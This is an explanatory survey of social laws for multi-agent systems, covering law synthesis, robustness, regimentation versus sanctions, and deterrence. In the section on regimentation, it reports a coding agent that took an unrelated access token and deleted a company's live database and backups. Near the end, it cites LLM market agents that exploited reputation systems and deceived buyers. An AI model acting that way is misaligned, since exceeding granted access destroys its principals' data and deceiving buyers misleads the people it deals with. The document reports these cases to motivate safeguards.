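Relaxing a law can also make an agent's strategy unreliable. Suppose two agents each choose between actions *a* and *b*, and both reach their goals unless agent 1 does *b* while agent 2 does *a*. If the law forbids agent 1 to do *b*, agent 2 can safely do either. Without the prohibition, agent 1 can still rely on *a* and agent 2 on *b*, but agent 2 can no longer rely on *a*. For designers who want to avoid this, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz define *minimally preserving* laws, where any relaxation would make some reliable strategy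 unreliable.

Minimality applies to software as well as vehicles. In another of their examples, programs on a network must all agree on 0 or 1 by a deadline. If the first programs to announce a value all started with the same one, the group must adopt it. One useful law appoints a "general", which announces a value in the first round, and every other program adopts that value and keeps it. Under the minimal law, any program may be among the first to announce, provided it reports its true starting value, and the group must end on the majority value among those first announcements. The general has to announce a value only if every other program has stayed silent until the last moment. Programs may switch values any number of times before the deadline.

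### When a simpler law is better

A permissive law may require more capable agents. A vehicle with a broken rear sensor can still obey the clockwise law, but it can't tell which row of the table applies to it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this to overtaking on a two-lane country road. A rule that permits overtaking when nothing is coming works only if drivers can see far enough, so at night, with unreliable headlamps, a complete ban may be better.

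They therefore propose *simplicity* as a second criterion. Any law groups an agent's situations into classes and permits the same moves in every situation within a class. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other's classes without splitting any, and a law is simple if no useful law is simpler. The minimal law for the ring has three classes, one for each row of the table, while the clockwise law has one.

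On the ring, no law is both simple and minimal. A law with several classes is not simple, because the one-class law "always clockwise" can replace it. A law with only one class permits the same moves everywhere. If it permits two or more moves, vehicles can collide. If it permits only one, it is not minimal, because the designer can relax it for vehicles with no others nearby.

The grid does have a law that meets both criteria, a variant of the crowded-grid law for robots that know their own position but can't see one another. The robots start at different points on the border and drive round it, but those inside may go either left or up. Each step inside takes a robot one step further from the lower right corner, so robots that begin at different distances never meet. The two criteria don't conflict here largely because the robots can't see one another. On the ring, a designer can always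 relax the clockwise law by adding "if nobody is near", but these robots couldn't apply that condition.

### Laws that cost or change as little as possible

A minimal law may also be expensive to implement. The minimal law for the ring requires sensors on every vehicle, whereas the clockwise law requires none. Ågotnes and Wooldridge have proposed weighing a law's benefits against its costs, which can favour a stricter law if it is cheaper to run. This comparison is harder to make when the agents bear the costs, because in an open system only a robot's owner may know what a detour costs.

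In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge instead propose choosing the law that achieves the objective with the least change to the existing system. They reason that people accept small changes more readily, but they don't test whether this analogy with human society holds for artificial agents.

The difficulty is measuring how much a law changes the system. The simplest way is to draw the system as a diagram of states, with arrows for the possible steps between them, and count the arrows that the law deletes. This treats every arrow as equally important. In one example, an administrator can lend a laptop to a director or to one of several teachers. The director can return it or keep it, and the teachers can also pass it among themselves. If the law forbids the administrator to lend it to one of the teachers, the count rises by one, although that teacher can still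 get it from a colleague.

Suppose the objective is that the director should have no choice about what to do with the laptop. One law makes the director return it at the next step, and another makes the director keep it forever. Each law deletes one arrow, so counting deleted arrows doesn't distinguish them, but under the second law the teachers may never get the laptop back.

To capture this difference, Ågotnes and colleagues let the designer list the properties worth keeping in the system and rank them by importance. In their ranking, the most important property is that the laptop can always get back to the administrator, followed by that it can always reach the teachers, and then the director. The law that makes the director return the laptop preserves all three properties, while the law that makes the director keep it loses the two most important ones and so counts as a much larger change.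 However, somebody has to choose the ranking, and agents with different owners may not agree on it.

### Can a computer find the law?

Shoham and Tennenholtz devised their traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law, given a description of the agents' states and actions and a list of *focal states* between which every agent must be able to travel. They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed law, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

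The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. In the proof, an agent has to pass through a series of states. In each state, up to three actions can move it on, but each action works only if the law forbids its opposite, which the agent may need in another state. Choosing what to forbid is then equivalent to 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of making every statement in a list true at once.

A slow search for a law can be acceptable because the designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start, whereas the robots plan their routes all day. Many practical systems also have more structure than the worst case. If the agents are modular, the problem becomes *polynomial*, meaning that the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of states. A modular robot's state might consist of its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, with only a few laws affecting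 each. Ten components with two settings each produce 1,024 states, but a rule about the arm doesn't affect where the robot may drive.

Shoham and Tennenholtz found another case that can be solved in polynomial time, for agents with few possible moves in each state. It requires a fixed number of focal states, plans that always pass through the same sequence of states, and very short plans. If the designer drops any of these requirements, the problem is NP-complete again.

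Road networks can be easier still. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz cite a result by Onn and Tennenholtz that a network always has a useful traffic law if it stays connected when one junction closes, and that a computer can construct this law efficiently. A warehouse operator could therefore help the robots more by adding an aisle that removes a dead end than by buying a faster computer.

A natural way to find a more permissive law is to start with a useful law and remove prohibitions one by one. But Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether the law would still be useful without one particular prohibition is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Lifting the prohibition may let one agent create situations that the other can't identify straight away, so the other needs a plan that works while it is still learning how its surroundings behave.

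There is an efficient method for the special case in which two agents each have a basic plan to protect. It assumes that agent 2 follows its plan and checks the states agent 1 could reach in the meantime. It forbids an action by agent 1 only if that action would push agent 2 off its plan, then repeats the process with the agents' roles swapped. Every other action remains legal, so the result is a minimal law. But the method includes no safety goals and protects an agent only while that agent keeps to its plan, so the law guarantees nothing if both agents depart from their plans.

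More expressive laws are not necessarily harder to find. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) considers laws whose conditions are written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. For example, such a law could let a robot enter an aisle only if it is guaranteed to be able to leave. Finding such a law is NP-complete, as it is for laws with simpler conditions.

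### Rules that need a memory

The laws so far have no memory, so they permit the same actions whenever the same state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that such laws are sometimes not enough. In their example, a producer can serve one consumer at a time, two consumers keep asking for the same product, and the objective is that neither waits forever. When both are waiting, a law without memory can only forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. In the first two cases one consumer is never served, and in the third the producer may serve the same consumer every time.

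Taking turns solves the problem, but the rule needs a record of whose turn it is, because the two requests look the same each time. Huang and colleagues call rules with such a record *dynamic*. A designer could instead put the record in the environment, for instance on a sign above the counter. An ordinary rule such as "serve the consumer named on the sign" would then work, though something would still have to keep the sign up to date.

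Finding a dynamic rule is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that in the worst case any general method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system and the objective. The record may also need exponentially many settings. But turn-taking between two consumers needs only two settings, so a designer who suspects that turn-taking will work can write the rule down and have a computer check it.

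In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues allow a wider range of objectives, including statements about what particular groups should and shouldn't be able to do. Suppose a city wants to prevent a group of young offenders from organising a road race. Banning everyone from driving fast would achieve this, but it would also slow down ambulances. If the city adds to its objective that ambulances must be able to drive fast, a computer can't return the blanket ban and has to find a narrower rule, such as a speed limit for the offenders alone. A regulator who wants to protect some freedom should therefore include it in the objective, because a search for any rule that works may otherwise return one that removes it.

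This generality requires a lot of computing time, which grows as a tower of exponentials. The tower's height depends on how the objective nests claims about what agents can and can't do. In typical cases the growth is doubly or triply exponential. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^*x*) is about 4.3 billion when *x* is 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when *x* is 6. Choosing which existing rules to repeal to meet a new objective also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

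These figures describe the hardest instances, and many real ones may be easier. Still, a regulator can't expect to compute an ideal law from a complete model of a large warehouse. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's short argument about vehicles X and Y covers a ring of any size, with any number of vehicles. Where people can find a regular pattern like this, they can guarantee an objective in systems far too large for a general search.

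### What if somebody disobeys?

A useful law protects an agent against anything the others may lawfully do, but not against lawbreaking. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by asking how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz point out that an agent with a faulty sensor may break the law without knowing it.

A stricter definition of usefulness can allow for this. A law is robust to *k* violators if its safety goals hold even when any *k* agents do whatever they like. Neither law for the ring is robust to a single violator. If one vehicle breaks down and stops, the clockwise law forces the vehicle behind to drive into it. Under the minimal law, that vehicle can see the obstacle and stop in time, provided nobody is directly behind it. In a tight convoy it must still move clockwise, and it crashes. The more permissive law is safer here because law-abiding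 vehicles can use their remaining freedom to protect themselves.

Sometimes no robust law exists. For example, suppose a ring has a vehicle at every station and one of them is a rogue. If the law makes the vehicle ahead of the rogue stay put, the rogue can drive into it. If the law makes that vehicle move, it must either back into the rogue's station or move forward, which forces every vehicle ahead to move too and sends the last one into the rogue's station. Either way, the rogue can cause a collision by staying where it is. Only adding space or removing vehicles would help, and the operator has to do that.

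Even where robust laws are possible, checking them can take far more work. Among 100 agents there are 161,700 possible groups of three violators and about 75 million groups of five. A designer can avoid checking each group if a general argument covers them all, such as one based on the distance between vehicles.

Research on finding laws by computer has mostly assumed that agents will obey them. Huang and colleagues treat their rules as hard constraints, and suggest penalising forbidden actions instead as future work. Alechina and colleagues concentrate on regimented rules, which agents cannot break, though they say their method is easy to adapt to sanctions. When the robots belong to other people, such guarantees depend on the owners' willingness to comply. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore looks for laws that self-interested agents would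 keep.

A newcomer may also disobey because it doesn't know the rules. Huang and colleagues consider an agent that joins a running system, knows which sets of rules might be in force, and has to work out which one applies from what it sees. In their market, producers may serve consumers either in a fixed rotation or in order of arrival. If everyone asks again as soon as they have received their goods, the newcomer can never tell the two systems apart. If it can cancel its request and ask again, it can tell which system is in force, because it loses its place when consumers are served in order of arrival.

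A designer can quickly check whether every newcomer will eventually recognise the rules, however it acts. It is much harder to check whether a newcomer could discover them by choosing its actions cleverly. That problem is PSPACE-complete, as is predicting the group of symbol-swapping agents described earlier. Publishing the rules makes both checks unnecessary, provided that newcomers can read them.

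### What if the goals change?

The designer of a useful law needs to know which goals the agents might have, but not which ones they will have at a given time. On the ring, any station may be a destination, and the law works without agents announcing theirs. The guarantee no longer holds if an agent acquires a kind of goal the designer didn't consider.

Shoham and Tennenholtz discuss such a case, in which their traffic laws keep the robots moving, but a robot that assembles parts may need to stand still and block the others. They suggest setting aside separate workstations for different robots and job lengths, spaced so that no robot has to go far to reach one. Similarly, robots that prefer different speeds could have separate lanes. In both cases the designer has to revise the law, and the robots have to learn the new version. A minimal law can postpone such revisions but can't prevent them,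 because it is minimal only for the goals the designer started with.

Alechina and colleagues make no assumptions about the agents' goals and preferences, because the regulator of an open system often can't find out what they are. The regulator specifies only what the system must achieve and what particular agents must remain able to do. If the regulator specifies that an ambulance must be able to park, the ambulance is guaranteed its place, but a delivery van with an equally urgent need has no guarantee until somebody changes the rules.

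## Should breaking a rule be impossible or merely costly?

Suppose a warehouse operator wants no robot to drive faster than 2 metres per second, although many can reach 4. The operator could regiment the rule by fitting every robot with a speed limiter that cuts the power to the motor at 2 metres per second. Or it could enforce the rule by hanging cameras over the aisles and fining the owner of any robot that goes faster.

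Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe regimentation and enforcement as changes to a game. In their notation, *pre* → [*a*]*viol* means that doing *a* when *pre* holds leads to a violation. Here, *pre* is being in an aisle and *a* is speeding. Suppose a robot gains 1 from speeding and 0 from obeying. Regimentation removes speeding from the game, so the robot can only obey. Enforcement leaves speeding in the game but makes it irrational. For example, a fine of 2 that the robot is certain to pay reduces its payoff from speeding to −1.

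### A limiter or a camera

As long as the limiters and brakes work, the limiters guarantee that every robot can stop within a metre of where it starts braking, whoever programmed it. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs *v*²/4 metres to stop from speed *v*, which is 1 metre at the limit and 4 metres at twice the limit.

Fines make speeding rarer but don't eliminate it. If the robots make 5,000 trips a day and speed on one trip in 1,000, the operator can expect about five violations a day. If the violations are independent, at least one robot will speed on 99.3% of days. The operator therefore can't promise a worker that the next robot will stop in time.

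The two methods also require different information. The cameras have to identify each robot and measure its speed wherever the rule matters. Haynes, Luck and colleagues point out in *Engineering the emergence of norms* that a regulator may lack the resources to watch every agent strictly. With limiters, the operator doesn't have to watch the traffic, but does have to know that every robot has a working limiter. In an open system the operator can't check the robots' software, so it might attach a sealed limiter to each robot at the entrance, or build the limit into the floor with speed bumps.

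Now suppose a loaded shelf starts to topple, which the designer never considered. A robot driving beneath it has 4 seconds to cover the 12 metres to safety. With the limiter it covers 8 metres, and the shelf lands on it. Without the limiter it can speed up to 3 metres per second, get clear and incur a fine, which the operator may decide to waive. Noriega and colleagues distinguish norms with automatic sanctions from norms whose enforcers may use their judgement, and only the second kind allows a waiver.

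Letting a robot speed helps only if the robot judges well when to do it, though. It might mistake a shadow for a falling shelf and run into somebody, or its owner might report emergencies that never happened. Adding an override button to the limiter doesn't solve this, because if the robot can press it at any time, the operator again has to check afterwards whether there was a good reason.

The operator can also combine the methods by setting the limiter at 3 metres per second and fining any robot that exceeds 2. The robot under the shelf then escapes, and no robot needs more than 2.25 metres to stop. The fine keeps most traffic slow, and the limiter caps the danger from robots that ignore the fine.

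Grossi and colleagues add another method, which is to let the agent act and cancel the result if it breaks a rule. They call this a *retarded precondition*, because the system checks a condition after the action instead of before it. A database, for instance, can accept an update and reverse it if another program was changing the same record. One of their examples is a ban on throwing a six. The only way to regiment this ban directly is to ban throwing dice, but a system that can cancel throws lets everyone play and reverses only the sixes. Cancelling can't help with speeding robots, because nobody can reverse a collision.

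### Building a rule into the message system

Software agents mostly act by sending messages, so a regulator who controls the messages can regiment much of what they do. Electronic institutions work this way. García-Camino (2010), in *Normative Regulation of Open Multi-agent Systems*, gives the example of a wire factory that holds an auction to find suppliers of copper. Each supplier's agent connects to its own *governor*, a program that belongs to the institution, and can reach the auction only through it. A bid then goes through these steps:

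1. The supplier's agent sends the bid to its governor.
2. The governor checks whether the agent has the role of supplier, whether the bid has the right form, and whether the auction has reached a stage at which suppliers may bid.
3. If the bid passes, the governor forwards it and the auction moves on. If it fails, the bid goes no further.

A late bid therefore has no effect, regardless of how the supplier's agent works internally. Grossi and colleagues cite AMELI, the software that runs electronic institutions, as a typical case of regimentation.

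The governor can't make the winner deliver the copper, so García-Camino's buyers also set fines for failed deliveries. This makes the rules harder to apply, because what happens in one activity changes what an agent may do in another. A winning bid in the auction creates a duty to deliver, and missed deliveries may lead to a ban on bidding. If one rule permits all suppliers to bid and another bans one of them because of its record, the governor needs to know which rule prevails. García-Camino argues that the system should resolve such conflicts itself, and provides algorithms to do so at run time.

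Minsky and Ungureanu proposed law-governed interaction, which regiments messages without a central institution. Each agent has a *controller*, a trusted program between the agent and the network, and every controller applies the same law. The controller keeps a short record of what its agent has done. Whenever the agent sends or receives a message, the controller does what the law prescribes for that message given the record, which may be to pass the message on, block it, alter it or update the record.

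Suppose the law lets each robot hold at most two reservations for charging points. When a robot with one reservation requests another, its controller forwards the request and raises the count to two. It then blocks further requests until the robot gives up a reservation. No controller needs information about what the other robots are doing, so the operator can add robots without overloading a central program.

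For the same reason, a controller can't directly apply a limit on the total number of reservations. But the designer can turn that limit into a local rule by issuing 50 tokens and requiring one for each reservation. Robots may pass tokens to one another, but the controllers prevent copying, so there can never be more than 50 reservations, although nobody counts them.

Governors and controllers can regiment only what passes through them. A controller can block a robot's request for a charging point but can't stop the robot from driving to one and plugging itself in. Blocking can enforce prohibitions but not duties, because it can't make an agent act. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a library, which has no way to regiment the return of its books within two weeks. Noriega and colleagues say the same of commerce in general, where nobody can stop a seller from taking the money and failing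 to ship the goods. A marketplace could regiment the payment by holding it until the goods arrive, but the seller would still decide whether to ship.

Agents built on language models already exchange messages through shared protocols, which would be a natural place for such controls. The Model Context Protocol, for example, connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol lets them find one another and delegate work. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) argues that such protocols handle coordination, including identity, discovery and message passing, but cannot express governance. A firm that wants governors or controllers for its agents has to add them.

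### Does only enforcement respect autonomy?

A limiter, like the gate on the one-way lane, prevents a robot from deciding whether to obey, while a fine lets it decide. Only enforcement therefore seems to respect norm autonomy, and Noriega and colleagues include this in what they mean by regulation, which they describe as control despite autonomy.

The disagreement is about how much norm autonomy is worth. Grossi and colleagues defend it because whoever makes a norm can't foresee every circumstance, so it can be better to let agents adapt to the circumstances they meet. Haynes and colleagues add that regimentation may make a system less useful when its agents have to solve problems the designer didn't expect, perhaps with abilities the designer didn't know they would have. Both arguments are about benefits to the system, and neither implies that agents have a right to break rules.

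Enforcement may also preserve less autonomy than it seems to. If the fine for speeding were the owner's entire fleet, a robot could still speed, but hardly any emergency would justify it. And many agents have no norm autonomy for a limiter to take away. Yan and colleagues reviewed proposals for agents that represent norms internally and found that most had obedience built into their design.

The main argument for making violations impossible is that some harms are too grave or too permanent to leave to deterrence. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that runs a platform for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a routine task to a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, the agent hit a credential mismatch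 and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the company's live database along with the backups. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service.

A sanction would have done little good here. A fine cannot restore a database, and the threat of one deters only an agent that expects it and understands what it is about to do. An agent that thinks it is cleaning up a test system has no reason to weigh the penalty for destroying a live one. The deletion would have failed, whatever the agent decided, if the token had worked only in the staging environment, and Crane could have reversed it if the storage provider had kept deleted volumes for a week. Neither measure would have interfered with the routine task.

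Grossi and colleagues note that policymakers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, but that policymakers also make mistakes and have to write norms without knowing the circumstances in which they will apply. They conclude that most people prefer enforcement, at least where the legal system is reliable. The agent's mistake is much more dangerous when it could delete a company's only records, but the rule-maker's may be more dangerous when the rule is a speed limit in an empty aisle.

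### A criterion for choosing

A regulator can regiment a rule only if the rule forbids something and the regulator controls the means of doing it. Where that is the case, the decision comes down to comparing the harm that violations would do under enforcement with the benefit of the exceptions that regimentation would prevent. Ignoring the cost of equipment, the regulator should regiment if

*nh*(1 − *r*) > *xv*

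where *n* is the number of harmful incidents a year to expect under enforcement, *h* is the harm each one does, and *r* is the share of that harm that somebody can repair. On the other side, *x* is the number of times a year when breaking the rule would do more good than harm, and *v* is the net benefit each time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are five violations of the speed limit a day, or 1,825 a year. If one in 1,000 causes a collision, *n* is about 1.8. Suppose also that genuine emergencies arise ten times a year and that speeding saves £5,000 each time, so *xv* is £50,000. In an aisle where people walk, a collision might do £200,000 of irreparable harm. Enforcement would then lead to about £365,000 of injuries a year, more than speeding saves, so the operator should install limiters. In an aisle used only by robots, a collision might cost £2,000. The annual harm would then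 be about £3,650, so cameras are the better choice.

When violations are hard to detect, *n* rises because agents have less reason to obey. A rule of this kind is therefore a good candidate for regimentation. If the regulator can neither observe violations nor control the means of committing them, it has to rely on the agents' own willingness to obey.

Whether harm can be reversed can matter as much as how severe it is. If a database has separate backups, most of the harm from deleting it can be repaired and *r* is close to 1, so it may be reasonable to let an agent delete things and correct it afterwards. Without backups, *r* is close to 0. It is sometimes easier for a regulator to raise *r*, for example by delaying deletions, than to make the rule impossible to break.

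The value of exceptions is the hardest quantity to estimate, because it includes emergencies that nobody has thought of. An enforced rule helps, because each fine the operator waives records an exception worth making. A limiter produces no such record unless it logs the robots' attempts to go faster. Where the possible harm is small and repairable, a regulator can therefore start with enforcement and regiment the rule later if good exceptions turn out to be rare. This experiment would be reckless if the harm could destroy the whole system. Comparing averages would also be misleading in that case, because the system would not survive for later benefits to make up for the loss.

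Many systems need to make breaking some rules impossible and breaking others costly, because they can't block every violation in advance. In the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms choose how much to produce. If an agent asks for more than its firm's capacity, the software lets it try again a limited number of times, then imposes a feasible amount. The software can't block collusion in the same way, because firms collude by producing less than they would in competition, and a firm acting alone can legally choose a low quantity. The regulator has to look for a pattern across firms and rounds, and respond to it afterwards.

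### Who should apply the rule?

Whether a rule can be regimented also depends on who applies it. In 2025 Yan and colleagues proposed a scheme for comparing designs, starting with what a regulator can do while the system runs. The regulator can regiment a norm, enforce it, or *adapt* it by changing it as the agents or their surroundings change.

The scheme then classifies regulation by where it takes place. In *organisation-centred* regulation, the norms and the means of applying them lie outside the agents, as with the warehouse operator's cameras. In *agent-centred* regulation, the agents hold the norms themselves, watch one another and respond to violations. Only an organisation can regiment, because Yan and colleagues define agents as autonomous. One agent can influence another's decision but can't take that decision away from it.

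Finally, the scheme separates *centralised* from *decentralised* regulation, according to how many components hold the norms and how many apply them. A single component applies the norms consistently and without negotiation, but it may become a bottleneck as the system grows. Several independent components share the work, but their decisions may conflict, so the system needs a way to resolve conflicts. By these definitions, law-governed interaction is partly decentralised, since many controllers apply one common law. Electronic institutions count as fully centralised even though every agent has its own governor, because enforcement decisions come from a single model of the organisation.

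Yan and colleagues argue for hybrids of organisation-centred and agent-centred regulation. In a smart city, they argue, no organisation can prescribe what to do in every situation without reducing the agents' autonomy. But if the agents do all the regulating, the system may become inconsistent or unpredictable, because each agent perceives only part of the city. In a hybrid, the organisation can regiment a few norms that protect the whole system, while agents enforce other norms and adapt them to local conditions. In the warehouse, the operator might set the limiters and let the robots in each aisle agree on a lower speed when the aisle gets crowded.

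Researchers have built very few hybrid systems. Of the 11 software frameworks in the review, eight are organisation-centred, two are agent-centred and only one, ANTE, is a hybrid. Agents in ANTE negotiate contracts with one another and adapt the rules by renegotiating. A central component monitors whether they keep to the contracts, applies sanctions and assesses how far each agent can be trusted. ANTE doesn't regiment anything, so none of the 11 combines regimentation by an organisation with regulation by the agents themselves. Yan and colleagues leave a systematic comparison of the options to future work, so their case for hybrids, though plausible, rests for now on reasoning about the weaknesses of the alternatives.

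### When a strict protocol stops the trade

A simulation that Harvard Business Review described in 2026 gives some idea of what a rigid procedure can cost. Agents acted for firms on both sides of a market and tried to arrange business with one another. The researchers varied four things:

- how much commercially relevant information the firms disclosed
- how much the agents could decide for themselves
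- whether agents could see signals of one another's reputation
- how rigidly a protocol structured their interaction

Of the four, only disclosure helped consistently. With more information, agents were better able to arrange viable exchanges. Visible reputations helped mainly at the start, making agents more likely to engage with a potential partner, propose an exploratory meeting and rate an opportunity as viable. Greater decision rights helped most later, when agents had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it.

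Under the structured protocol, fewer exchanges progressed through the early and middle stages, so a rule meant to discipline the interaction seems to have suppressed it. This fits the worry about regimentation, since a fixed order of steps prevents an agent from asking an unexpected question or skipping a pointless one. Disclosure, by contrast, gives agents more information without restricting what they can do.

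The article reports the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of simulated exchanges, so it doesn't show whether a strict protocol reduces a market's trade by 2% or by half. Progress towards a deal is also an incomplete measure of success. A protocol that prevented bad deals would reduce the number of exchanges too, and a market operator might welcome that.

Other experiments suggest that markets of language-model agents do need rules of some kind. In the simulated online shops of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers had to rely on advertisements and ratings. The agents exploited weaknesses in the reputation system unprompted, and they deceived less when the market enforced warrants that backed the sellers' claims. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines a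 similar problem with four expert sellers and four consumers. Liability solved the problem in its single-round markets, so it was not tested in the 16-round ones. Warrants and liability apply to what a seller delivers and leave the agents free to negotiate. That may be why they can reduce cheating without the drawbacks of a fixed script, although no experiment has yet compared the two approaches in the same market.

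Firms may not be ready for either. Harvard Business Review also surveyed 55 executives who work on finding business customers, and only 45% agreed that their company was prepared for a market in which AI agents generate or accept sales leads. The article advises firms to begin with limited pilot projects, restrict the agents' permissions and require a review before an agent affects a real commitment. Such a review takes away the agents' decision rights at the stage where those rights were most useful in the simulation. It can still be worth the lost trade when a deal is large and hard to cancel. For a small order that the buyer can return, the firm could let the agent commit and check a sample of its deals afterwards.

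## When will self-interested agents obey?

A rule that agents can break works only if they have a reason to follow it. When agents care only about their own payoffs, a regulator can use game theory to check whether they have such a reason and, if not, to calculate how large a sanction would give them one.

### Two robots and one charger

Suppose two firms each run a robot in the same warehouse, and the robots share a charging point. The operator's rule is that a robot must unplug after ten minutes if the other is waiting. An agent's *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. Here it is what the robot earns its firm in a night, in pounds, with A's payoff first in each cell:

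| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

Both firms do better if both robots keep the rule than if both break it. But breaking it is each robot's *best response*, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other does. If B keeps the rule, A earns £300 by breaking it and £200 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A earns £150 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others'. The only equilibrium here is for both robots to break the rule. In the corridor, "keep right" needed no sanction, because a robot that kept left would have got stuck.

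Suppose the operator catches every violation and charges a fine. If the fine is £100 or more, both robots keeping the rule is an equilibrium, since a robot that broke it alone would earn no more than £200. But both robots breaking the rule may also be an equilibrium. With a fine of £120, they would earn £30 each, and a robot that switched alone to keeping the rule would earn nothing. Only a fine above £150 makes keeping the rule the best response whatever the other robot does.

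If the robots meet every night, they might keep the rule without a fine. Suppose each would respond to a violation by breaking the rule on every later night. A robot that breaks it tonight gains £100 but loses £50 on each later night. If δ is the chance each night that the robots will meet again the next night, a robot does at least as well by obeying when 100 ≤ 50δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least two thirds. The operator can't count on this in an open system, where firms withdraw their robots when trade requires it.

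*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treats the decision to comply as a game of the same kind. In its example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time, and the rule is that the holder must always pass it on. Each agent scores 2 if both comply. If only one complies, it scores 0 and the other scores 3, and if neither does, both score 0. Both agents therefore do better with the rule than without it, but each does best by breaking it while the other complies. Because the scores only rank the outcomes, a regulator can use them to tell that the rule is unstable, but not to set a fine that would stabilise it. To do that, the regulator has to measure the gain from a violation in the same units as the loss from the fine.

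### How large must a sanction be?

Real monitors miss violations, so an agent has to weigh a certain gain against a possible loss. If it cares only about its average payoff, it has no reason to break the rule when

*pS* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance that a violation leads to a sanction, *S* is the loss from the sanction, and *G* is the gain from the violation. This is the *deterrence condition*. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who used it to motivate the sanctions in their simulated markets, include in *S* both fines and the earnings an agent loses while suspended. They point out that the agents don't have to value the rule at all. A pure profit-maximiser that would collude if left alone will comply if the sanction is large and likely enough.

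Suppose a robot gains £100 each night it breaks the charging rule and has a 25% chance of being sanctioned each time. The loss from a sanction must then be at least £100/0.25 = £400 so that the robot doesn't expect to profit from breaking the rule.

The gain and the chance of a sanction have to cover the same period, though. If the operator checks the charging records only every five rounds, and each check has a 25% chance of leading to a sanction, the robot can collect £500 before it risks a sanction. The loss must then be at least £2,000. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the gain from one round with the chance of a sanction during a whole monitoring window, which is right only if the window lasts one round. An operator who made this mistake here would set the loss at £400, so the robot would gain £500 and expect to lose only £100.

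Because only the product *pS* matters, a regulator could in theory save on monitoring and raise the fine. If the chance of a sanction is 1%, a fine of £50,000 is needed to outweigh £500. But a small firm may not have £50,000, and a firm could leave the warehouse without paying. Suspension has a limit too, since it costs a robot only what it would have earned. At £200 a night, a suspension must last ten nights to reach £2,000. One remedy is to demand a deposit on entry. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) analyses systems that combine deposits with reputation. In these systems, confiscating a deposit is called *slashing*.

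The same paper compares violations by their *deterrence ratio*, the gain from a violation divided by how well the observed outcomes distinguish it from compliance. The violation with the highest ratio is the hardest to deter, even if another is more profitable. Suppose overstaying at the charger gains a robot £100 and raises its chance of being fined by 25 percentage points, while faking a low battery to jump the queue gains it £30 and raises the chance by 5 points. The ratios are £400 and £600, so a single fine for both has to be at least £600. The formula uses the rise in the chance of a fine because a robot that complies may also be fined by mistake, and only the added risk gives it a reason to comply.

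Some regulators make the sanction grow with each offence. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a defector's sentence lengthens with its record, and argues that forward-looking agents will avoid building up a record even if the first offences are punished lightly. But suppose the operator always catches the robot, which gains £100 from each violation and is fined £40 for the first, £80 for the second and £120 for the third. Unless the robot expects to need a violation later, it profits from the first two however far ahead it looks. If it foresees one emergency in which it will have to overstay, it does best to break the rule for ordinary gain only once, because a second such violation would earn it £20 after the fine but add £40 to the fine for the emergency.

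### Laws that nobody gains by breaking

Tennenholtz looked for laws that need no sanctions because breaking them doesn't pay. His agents judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome. This suits a contractor who is paid for the number of tasks it can promise to complete, and who therefore cares about what it can guarantee. For two such agents, a social law is *stable* if it meets three conditions:

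1. Each agent has a permitted strategy that guarantees it a payoff of at least *t*, a level the designer chooses, as long as the other obeys.
2. No forbidden strategy guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do, again as long as the other obeys.
3. All of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee it the same payoff, so it has no reason to ignore any of them.

A looser law can be more stable than a strict one. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents each put money into one of four investments, A to D, and the designer wants each to earn at least 1. The payoffs to agent 2 work like this:

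| | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 chooses A or B** | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 2 chooses C** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent 2 chooses D** | 2 | 0 |

If the law requires agent 1 to choose A, agent 2 can exploit this by choosing D, and if it requires B, agent 2 can choose C. No law that prescribes a single choice for each agent is both stable and good enough. But a law that only requires agent 1 to choose either A or B is stable, because agent 2 doesn't know which one agent 1 will choose, and either C or D might earn it nothing. In this case, the designer gets more obedience by leaving agent 1 more choice.

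This depends heavily on how the agents reason. An agent that maximises its average payoff will break the law unless it thinks agent 1 is equally likely to choose A and B. If it thinks A has a 60% chance, for example, it expects 1.2 from D. But Tennenholtz shows that the law remains stable for agents that minimise their greatest *regret*, meaning the most they could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The greatest regret is 1 for an agent that obeys and 2 for one that chooses C or D.

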